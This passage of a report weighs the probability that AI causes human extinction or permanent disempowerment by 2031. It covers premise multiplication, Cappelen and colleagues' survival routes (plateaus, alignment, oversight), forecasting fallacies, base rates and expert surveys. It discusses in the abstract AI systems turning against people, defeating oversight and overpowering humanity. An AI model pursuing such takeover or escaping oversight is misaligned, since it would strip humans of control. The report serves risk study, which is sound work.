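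Huckins's argument from past predictions is also limited, because forecasting that AI will become capable and hard to control is different from forecasting that it will defeat everyone who tries to stop it, and the second forecast hasn't been tested. Heaven is probably close to right about extinction by the end of 2031. His confidence would be much harder to justify about permanent disempowerment, because that could begin with companies and governments willingly giving AI access and authority.

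## How to put a probability on something that has never happened

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the probability by counting past cases. People can instead break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, or look for past events that resemble it. Both methods are sound in principle, but choices that look minor can change the answer a hundredfold.

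### Multiplying the premises

All three premises must be true for the argument's catastrophe to happen, so its probability is

$$P(1, 2, 3) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1, 2),$$

where the bar means "given". Someone who gives the premises probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.006, or 0.6%. Someone who gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.504, or about 50%. These two people differ by a factor of three on the first premise, four on the second and seven on the third, and therefore by a factor of 84 on the conclusion.

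Each probability should be estimated as if the earlier premises were true. The chance that AI acts against people, for example, has to be estimated for a world where somebody has built AI able to overpower humanity by the end of 2031. Progress in that world has been very fast and safety researchers have had little time to keep up, so the estimate should probably be higher than one based on today's phone assistants. The third premise likewise concerns an AI that is already acting against people. A competent AI would tend to act when it had a good chance of winning, so this estimate should probably be higher too.

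For AI acting on its own, defensible probabilities seem to run from about 10% to two in three for the first premise, 5% to 25% for the second and 10% to 50% for the third. The lowest figures multiply to 0.05% and the highest to about 8%. Each extreme requires choosing the lowest or the highest figure for all three premises, so something in between is easier to defend. For instance, probabilities of 40%, 15% and 25% give 1.5%. This calculation leaves out misuse by people and a gradual collapse, which would add to the figure.

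### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), describes four ways humanity might survive AI. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, and in a cultural plateau, people ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, humanity can survive through alignment, where the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity, or through oversight, where people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

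Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. The calculation multiplies their probabilities of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is $0.5^4$, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues work through the estimates of several imaginary people.

| Probability that each safeguard works | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
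|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist gives each safeguard a probability of failure only nine times the strong optimist's, but the pessimist's final probability is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think every safeguard faces serious difficulties, so they reject the strong optimist's figures and put the risk at 5% or more. They also argue that someone who is 80% confident that one of the plateaus will save humanity can put the risk below 5% only if they are more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would save it otherwise.

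However, their estimate covers a few thousand years. It also counts a drastic, long-lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, as destruction. The long period matters most to their case against oversight. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up over millennia. They add up to much less over five years. A plateau is also far easier to believe in over a short period, because an ordinary delay is enough. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI is not powerful enough by the end of 2031. If that fails, give a ban a 5% chance of working, alignment 80% and oversight 60%. The probability of destruction is then

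$$0.4 \times 0.95 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.03,$$

or about 3%.

Critics have questioned both the probabilities and the list. Rory Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that conflicting goals need not end in destruction. Countries seek power and often clash, but they do not inevitably annihilate one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which works only when the two sides have comparable strength, and that they never claimed alignment was certain to fail. Both points are fair, but a "serious difficulty" might reduce someone's confidence in alignment from 90% to 80% or to 20%, and their arguments do little to settle which.

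Leonard Dung, another philosopher, worries that the list of ways to survive is incomplete. For example, humanity might survive because many superhuman systems keep one another in check, even if none of them share human goals and people can no longer supervise them. Leaving out a way to survive makes the estimated risk too high. The traditional method lists ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so its estimate will be too low if it leaves one out. Dung therefore recommends using both methods, with the survival list giving an upper bound on the risk and the catastrophe list giving a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

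Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You might consider illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and a reason you hadn't considered would rarely make your estimate badly wrong. But we have often seen why people miss parties, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman AI, so there is less reason to trust that their list includes the likeliest ways to survive.

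### How a list of steps can mislead

Adding detail to a claim often makes it seem more probable, although it can never raise the claim's actual probability. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives an example from Joe Biden's presidency. Kamala Harris becoming president was at least as likely as Biden being removed from office and Harris becoming president, because she could also have won an election. Stories about AI can mislead in the same way. Suppose that in one story an AI hides its aims, earns money online, hires a laboratory and so on through seven steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. A reader may find every step convincing and conclude that the story is likely, but the probability that all seven steps happen is about 21%.

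Splitting an event into steps can also make it look far too improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination might fail, gave Trump about an even chance of getting through each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. Surviving the first three stages would have been strong evidence that Silver had underestimated Trump's appeal, so Silver should have given him a much better than even chance at the fourth.

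People also dislike giving probabilities near 100%. They may feel that 70% is generous for a step that is almost certain once the earlier steps have happened. Over ten steps, that caution can make a probable outcome look very improbable. A long chain also describes only one route to an outcome, so the outcome may be much more likely than the chain.

The number of items matters just as much in other kinds of list. Someone who thinks of ten ways for humanity to survive, and gives each a 30% chance given that the others have failed, will conclude that the risk is below 3%. Someone who thinks of twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a 3% chance, will put the risk at about 46%. A useful check is to merge or split some items and estimate again. If the answer changes a lot, it depended on the length of the list. The three-premise argument is short enough to limit this problem, but someone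 who gives each premise a cautious-sounding 20% will still end up below 1%.

Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but his main point is that averages can mislead when people are very unsure of the probabilities they multiply. Suppose a woman thinks each of three premises has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.01, with no idea which. The average is 0.455 for each premise and about 9.4% for all three together. But the risk is below 1% in seven of the eight possible combinations and 73% in the other.

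The woman can therefore say that the risk is probably tiny, but her credence should be 9.4% because she can't tell which combination is the real one. That figure is right only if the three uncertainties are independent. They might all depend on one unknown fact, such as how much power superior intelligence gives its owner. If they do, the three probabilities would all be high or all low, and her credence should be about 36%.

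### Looking for a precedent

Many people would rather start from a base rate. A simple rule, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a record into a probability. If something happened in $s$ of $n$ past cases, the probability that it happens in the next one is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2},$$

provided that, before seeing the record, you considered every possible rate equally likely. The table applies it to four reference classes that could include AI. The first two counts are only for illustration.

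| Reference class | Record | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies, if there have been 10,000 | None destroyed humanity | 0.01% |
| Predictions of doom, if there have been 100 | None came true | 1% |
| Technologies that experts have long feared could end humanity, if only nuclear weapons qualify | No catastrophe so far | 33% |
| Human species that met a more successful one (Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small humans of Flores) | All three vanished | 80% |

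None of these numbers is credible. AI is a new technology, people have predicted that it will bring doom, many experts fear it, and it may become more capable than we are. The records don't show which of these descriptions matters. Scientists also still dispute how much our own species caused other human species to disappear. Choosing a reference class requires some view of what makes a thing dangerous, and the three premises are an attempt to supply one.

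Deaths that AI has already caused are also a poor guide. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few to establish a trend. A trend based on them would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe present technology, and people are worried about future technology.

Sceptics appeal to failed predictions of doom more often than to any other class in the table. The blog post *On AI Doom* finds fewer true precedents than one might expect. Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it would not. Biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 were not mainly afraid of extinction, and they resumed in 1975 under safety rules. The public feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create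 a black hole, but experts never took this seriously. Most experts also reject the idea that global warming will inevitably wipe out humanity. Only nuclear war has caused experts comparable fear for a long time, and it took decades of diplomacy to make such a war less likely.

The post also mentions the millennium bug, a fault that many people expected to crash computers on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments had spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and when very little happened, much of the public decided that the danger had been a hoax. Such a failed prediction is poor evidence that people can safely ignore warnings, because if people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the record will look the same as if the danger had never existed.

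Still, the list makes predictions of doom look more reliable than they have been. It leaves out the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and warnings about AI with short deadlines, such as Musk's comment in 2014. Neither man was an uninformed crank. Their failures are a good reason to distrust arguments that merely sound plausible, especially those with a deadline, but a much weaker reason to reject an argument whose steps can be examined separately.

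Nobody can look back on a prediction of human extinction that came true. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom point out that any observers will find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous their surroundings were. If a thousand civilisations received warnings of extinction and 900 of them perished, historians in the other hundred would all report that every such warning had been false. Milan Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes a similar bias in the geological record. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs had to be within a narrow range of sizes to lead to humans, so the disasters in our past may make the world look safer than it is.

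This weakens the argument from failed predictions, but only for extinction. Many people would have survived Ehrlich's famines or a collapse caused by the millennium bug, and they could have recorded that the warnings were right. People would also survive permanent disempowerment. The fact that none of these lesser disasters has happened is therefore evidence, though mostly about a world without powerful AI.

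Biologists have better data on extinction, because people have survived to record the disappearance of many other species. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, our chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly lower, and they think it is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. They find these estimates consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and doubt that survivorship bias affects them much.

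An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 1 in 17,000 over five years. Anyone who thinks humanity faces a much greater risk than that by the end of 2031 has to explain what has changed. A new invention is an acceptable explanation, because humanity's 200,000 years of survival are no evidence about dangers our ancestors never faced.

### Converting a century into five years

Many estimates cover a decade or a century. If the risk is the same every year, a probability of $P$ over $T$ years becomes

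$$1 - (1 - P)^{t/T}$$

over $t$ years. A 10% risk over a decade leaves a 90% chance of surviving. Surviving the decade means surviving two periods of five years, each with a probability of $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 94.9%. The risk in five years is therefore 5.1%. A 10% risk over a century is only 0.5% in five years. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 estimate of more than 10% by 2070 comes to a little over 1% for a five-year period.

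The same conversion can expose inconsistent beliefs. A 5% risk every five years adds up to 64% over a century. Someone who says 5% by 2031 but only 10% by 2126 must think that half of the century's risk falls in the first five years. That is possible, but they should be able to explain why the risk would drop so much afterwards.

Assuming a constant yearly risk makes sense for asteroids, because the solar system changes little from year to year. The danger from AI depends on which systems exist, and those change quickly. The risk that AI would overpower humanity in 2015 was practically zero. It could rise sharply once AI gains the necessary abilities, then fall again if developers learn to control it. Cappelen and colleagues likewise expect periods of relative danger, when new abilities appear before anyone knows how to make them safe.

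How much of a ten-year risk falls in the first five years therefore depends heavily on when powerful AI is expected to arrive. Two people might agree that such AI has an 80% chance of arriving within a decade, and that its arrival would have a one-in-eight chance of being followed soon after by a catastrophe. Both would then put the ten-year risk at 10%. If one thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI arrives in the first five years, her five-year risk is 8.75%. If the other puts that chance at 10%, his is 1.25%. The constant-risk formula would have given both of them 5.1%.

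The formula also assumes that people learn nothing as the years pass. If AI able to overpower humanity existed for five years without causing serious trouble, most people would sensibly lower their estimate for the next five. The danger may come from a single transition that goes either well or badly. In that case, a 10% risk this decade and a 10% risk this century could refer to the same event, and spreading the second figure evenly over a hundred years would be a mistake.

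### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations may contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that readers should not simply adopt that number, because it is the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the claim that the argument is sound. Then

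$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose the argument has only one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw and that, if it does, the catastrophe has only one chance in a thousand of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million. The reader's credence should be about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

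A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all of them checked papers as closely as the leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in 1–2% of cases, even though they know that lives depend on their arithmetic. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes. Even when the calculations are correct, the theory may be inadequate, or the researchers may have misapplied a good one.

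The Large Hadron Collider is an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. That figure may be correct if the physics behind it is right, but nobody can be nearly that sure that it is.

For AI, the formula makes it hard to justify the strong optimist's 0.01%. If the optimist admits a 10% chance that the reasoning is badly flawed, and a 3% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total is about 0.3%, thirty times the original figure. The formula affects pessimists too, as Ord and colleagues note. Someone might be 99% sure of doom because of an argument like Yudkowsky and Soares's. If that person allows a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and thinks the risk would then be 5%, the total falls to 80%. A moderate estimate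 of 5% falls only to 4.8% under the optimist's assumptions about error.

This reasoning is easy to abuse. The optimist's answer depends almost entirely on the 3%, which is a guess, and a larger guess would raise the estimated risk without any new evidence. A mistake in an argument for safety is also not evidence of danger. If someone had found an error in the collider calculations, the collider would still almost certainly have been safe.

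A second, independent argument for safety also helps, because both are unlikely to be wrong at once. Physicists had one for the collider, since cosmic rays with more energy than it produces have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. The separate reasons for doubting each of the three premises give similar but weaker protection. Someone could be wrong about only one premise, but a person who has badly underestimated AI might be wrong about all three.

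### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these probabilities are useless to governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that forecasters may study these questions and that companies may use the results. But a government that limits people's freedom has to be able to justify doing so to those people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify these numbers. They argue that if two forecasters announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting.

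They see three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but no past cases resemble AI closely enough. The second is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand how an asteroid's size relates to how often one hits the Earth, but there is no such theory for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it. The third is personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ enormously. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, fairly high estimates by AI experts of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were at least a hundred times fairly low estimates by superforecasters.

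Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot show whose forecasts of rare events to trust. They imagine two forecasters who always know the exact probability of an event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so exaggerates every smaller risk, sometimes enormously. Showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method and about a trillion with another. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring methods also give an unsure forecaster a reason to choose a higher number, because the penalty for calling something impossible is unlimited if it then happens.

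The argument about track records correctly shows that nobody can distinguish a forecaster who is right about one-in-a-million risks from one who calls them all 1%. But errors of several percentage points are easy to detect. If someone gives 200 separate events a 10% chance and only two of them happen, the forecasts were clearly too high. Track records can therefore sometimes help with disagreements like the one between people who put the risk from AI at 10% and those who put it at 1%. The more basic difficulty is that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI.

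Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting below the essay asked how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. This is a strong objection, because a government that cannot defend an estimate of 10% to a sceptic cannot defend 0.01% either, and it will still have to act as if the risk had some size.

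In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price discusses the engineers who had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. He argues that people who manage risks often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities based on experts' judgement, and that they have to use these when they must choose and doing nothing is one of the options. However, the *Challenger* engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights. Price calls the difference from AI one of degree, but it is a large one, and it justifies wider probability ranges and more willingness to change them.

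Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case when they object to how people use the numbers. "10%" sounds like a measurement, and a minister who hears it may not realise that another careful person would have said 0.1%. But a word like "serious" would still express a guess, and one that people interpret differently and nobody can check. Numbers also make it possible to see how far apart people are when they use the same word. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that description for someone with a figure about a thousand times lower.

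Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve, which is that AI risk has no natural baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equivalent, because the companies that build it already try to make it do what users want as part of making a good product. Two people could therefore both estimate the risk at 5%, one because she expects strict laws and the other because he thinks laws are unnecessary. Cappelen and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to estimate the risk separately for each course of action. An estimate of 6% if laboratories carry on as they are and 3% if governments enforce strict safety tests is far more useful to a minister than a single figure of 5%, even if all three figures are rough.

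## What surveys of experts found

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the risk from AI for ten years, and the results usually reach the public as a single figure, such as a 10% chance of extinction. Each figure depends on the exact question, who answered it and how the researchers combined the answers. Changing any of these can make the figure several times larger or smaller.

### The main results

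The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, asking nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures. The latest answers are therefore almost two years old and predate the incidents of 2026.

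*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked AI experts and superforecasters about extinction, and they could discuss and revise their answers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work, surveyed people due to attend, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported the results.

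| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Period | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | By 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 12% (AI experts), 2.1% (superforecasters) |
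| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 655 other AI researchers | The same | 100 years | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 661 other AI researchers | The same, because people cannot control AI | No limit | 10% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
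| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 experts | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society | Five years | 21.5% (a mean) |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and related work | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI that can improve itself is a major risk to humanity | Five years | None: 64% found it very or somewhat plausible |

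### What the surveys say about five years

None of these surveys asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction within five years, whether counted alone or together with permanent disempowerment. Several questions are similar, but each differs from the five-year claim in an important way.

Cybernews asked about the five-year period this report considers. According to Playtech, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% found it not plausible at all. These answers can't be read as probabilities, because somebody who gives an event one chance in fifty might well call it "somewhat plausible". Alliancy reports that a little over four in ten respondents gave an AI catastrophe this century a probability of at least 10%. Some people must therefore have called a major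 risk within five years plausible while giving a catastrophe this century less than a 10% chance. "Major risk" is also as vague here as in Musk's comment. The poll is good evidence that many researchers don't regard the five-year worry as absurd, though with 103 respondents the percentages could easily be off by nine points.

The Delphi study covers the right period and gives actual probabilities, but for a much milder outcome. It counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and even the lowest estimate of the cost of repairing the millennium bug was three times that. A million deaths would be terrible but, as explained under the third premise, very far from extinction. The definition includes some outcomes that resemble permanent disempowerment, such as "authoritarian lock-in", but the study gives no separate figure for them.

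Any existential catastrophe would also meet the study's definition, so the panel's answers set an upper limit on the five-year risk. The limit is too high to be much use. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be

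$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71.$$

The risks overlap a great deal. For example, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under several of them. The total risk is therefore probably much lower than the sum of the individual estimates. People who consider 24 dangers one at a time may also overestimate the probability of each.

The tournament's strictest question was about extinction, and participants also gave probabilities for 2030, eight years ahead. The AI experts' median was about 0.02%, and the superforecasters' was far lower. These figures are the closest to an expert estimate of extinction within five years, but they are badly out of date because the tournament ended shortly before ChatGPT's release. They also leave out disempowerment, which accounts for nearly all of the plausible risk by the end of 2031. The question about the death of a tenth of humanity, a threshold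 that the Forecasting Research Institute used again in 2026, concerns more than 800 million deaths, but humanity could recover from that too.

The AI Impacts figures allow a rough estimate of the risk within five years. A 5% risk over a century, spread evenly, comes to about 0.26% in five years, but the expected arrival of powerful AI is a better guide to when the risk falls. Grace and colleagues asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer in 2023 was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 18% by the end of 2031. If 18% of the risk fell in that time, the 5% median would become 0.9%, and the 10% median of the 2024 round would become 1.8%.

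So the surveys are compatible with a typical estimate between about 0.3% and 2%, but no respondent gave that estimate. The conversion assumes that early AI is no more dangerous than late AI. In the summit survey, people who expected AI sooner tended to give somewhat higher risks (the correlation between expected date and risk was −0.25). If AI researchers think the same way, more of the risk belongs in the early years.

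### How the wording changes the answer

Answers to the 2023 survey suggest that researchers' probabilities are unreliable. A catastrophe caused by loss of control cannot be more probable than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, while the group asked about AI in general gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The 2022 answers were inconsistent in the same way. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

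Forecasts of dates are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so it is hard to see how the difference could really be 69 years. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round the dates moved to 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who estimated the probability of machine intelligence by fixed years put it 34 years away, while those who named the year for a fixed probability put it 17 years away, though the two questions were practically the same.

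An experiment with college graduates produced a much larger effect. Researchers gave some participants examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of participants who gave a percentage. If AI researchers react in the same way, their median estimate of 5% could reflect little more than the format of the question.

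In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey's methods and gives good reasons to doubt that the effect is so large for researchers. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than others. But a smaller distortion is still possible. A researcher who would say "1 in 100" after thinking about lightning might write 5% on an ordinary form, and that difference would matter a great deal here. AI Impacts could test this by giving the "1 in X" version to half the respondents in its next round.

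Some people leave out the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" when they repeat the results. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view among researchers as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep building it. But the researchers could have been thinking mainly of a world where people survive without power. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but it sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar change to the Delphi study's result. It gives a one in five chance that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions", which leaves out the possibility that the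 catastrophe is purely financial.

Some researchers object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to answer it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his view that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Asking about extinction does make people think of it, but it is difficult to learn how probable researchers think extinction is without mentioning it. Also, half of the 2023 respondents considered everyday harms such as false information and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction.

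### Who answers and who doesn't

Dietterich's refusal raises the possibility that researchers who consider the risk negligible tend to ignore the survey, which would make the published median too high. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. In 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was one in a thousand, the typical AI researcher would think so too, whatever the survey found.

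A low response rate doesn't prove that the result is biased, since most people ignore surveys because they are busy. AI Impacts has fairly strong evidence that interest in AI risk did not produce its 2023 result. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Most importantly, respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everybody else, and they are unlikely to have taken part in order to warn people about the danger.

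However, the same evidence makes the survey less convincing as expert opinion. Someone who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines may be an excellent engineer, but his estimate of 5% is a first impression. Only about a tenth of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs.

A very small informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps 10% of the people who didn't respond had stayed away because of their opinions. Suppose this is right, that all of them would have put the risk near zero, and that the other nonrespondents resemble the people who responded. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Including all the nonrespondents would lower that share to about 53% and leave the median at 5%. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The same correction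 would lower that share to about 46% and bring the median below 10%, so the lower figure from 2023 is more dependable.

Surveys that choose their respondents differently can get very different answers. The median answer at the February summit was 25%, but the question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, not only AI. Most of the respondents had chosen their work because they were worried, and a critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular outlook. They may know the arguments better than almost anyone, but the way they were selected makes their median a poor estimate of the risk, just as a poll of priests would be a poor estimate of the probability that God exists.

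*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by a team at University College London. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Although the team's conclusion is nearly the opposite of AI Impacts', the two results don't contradict each other, because researchers can give a catastrophe a small but real probability and still worry more about other problems. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, respondents were more likely to be concerned about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with the wrong goals (46%). The London survey shows researchers' main concerns but not the probability they give to a catastrophe, and its response rate was only 4%.

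Some experts also refuse to give any number. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance at 60–80%, others called the risk low, and a third group said too little was known to make an estimate. A median would leave out the third group, whose answer may be as well considered as the others.

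### Laboratory staff and academics

The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few researchers from the companies that build the newest systems, who know the most about them, because it finds researchers through their publications and the leading companies have been publishing less. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from laboratories, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the leading laboratories were more willing than academics to expect explosive growth.

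One explanation is that laboratory staff have better information. They use models months before the public does and see how much of their own work the models can do. Another is that they chose to work at companies whose plans depend on rapid progress, many own shares in those companies, and their colleagues made the same choice. Both explanations could be true, and 25 interviews cannot separate their effects. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and through personal contacts and recommendations. This was a sensible way to collect arguments, but it does not reliably show how common each opinion is among experts.

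The Forecasting Research Institute found much less difference between groups in its expert panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons of these groups' forecasts showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. But only 20 of the 76 people from industry worked at one of five leading AI companies, so averaging could easily have hidden a difference between those companies' employees and everyone else.

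The risk by 2031 is considerably lower if the academics are right about explosive growth. Even if laboratory staff are right, a catastrophe isn't necessarily likely, because they know more than others mainly about how fast AI is improving. They have a smaller advantage in judging whether governments would manage to stop an AI that turned on people.

### Knowing about AI and knowing how to forecast

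Experts in a subject are not necessarily good at predicting its future. Grace and colleagues say this about their own respondents and cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly. Superforecasters have better forecasting records, but mostly on short-range political and economic questions. In the 2022 tournament, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about an eighth of the AI experts' median. Saeri and colleagues report only that the tournament put the risk at roughly 3%, which is the experts' figure, and do not mention the superforecasters' lower estimate.

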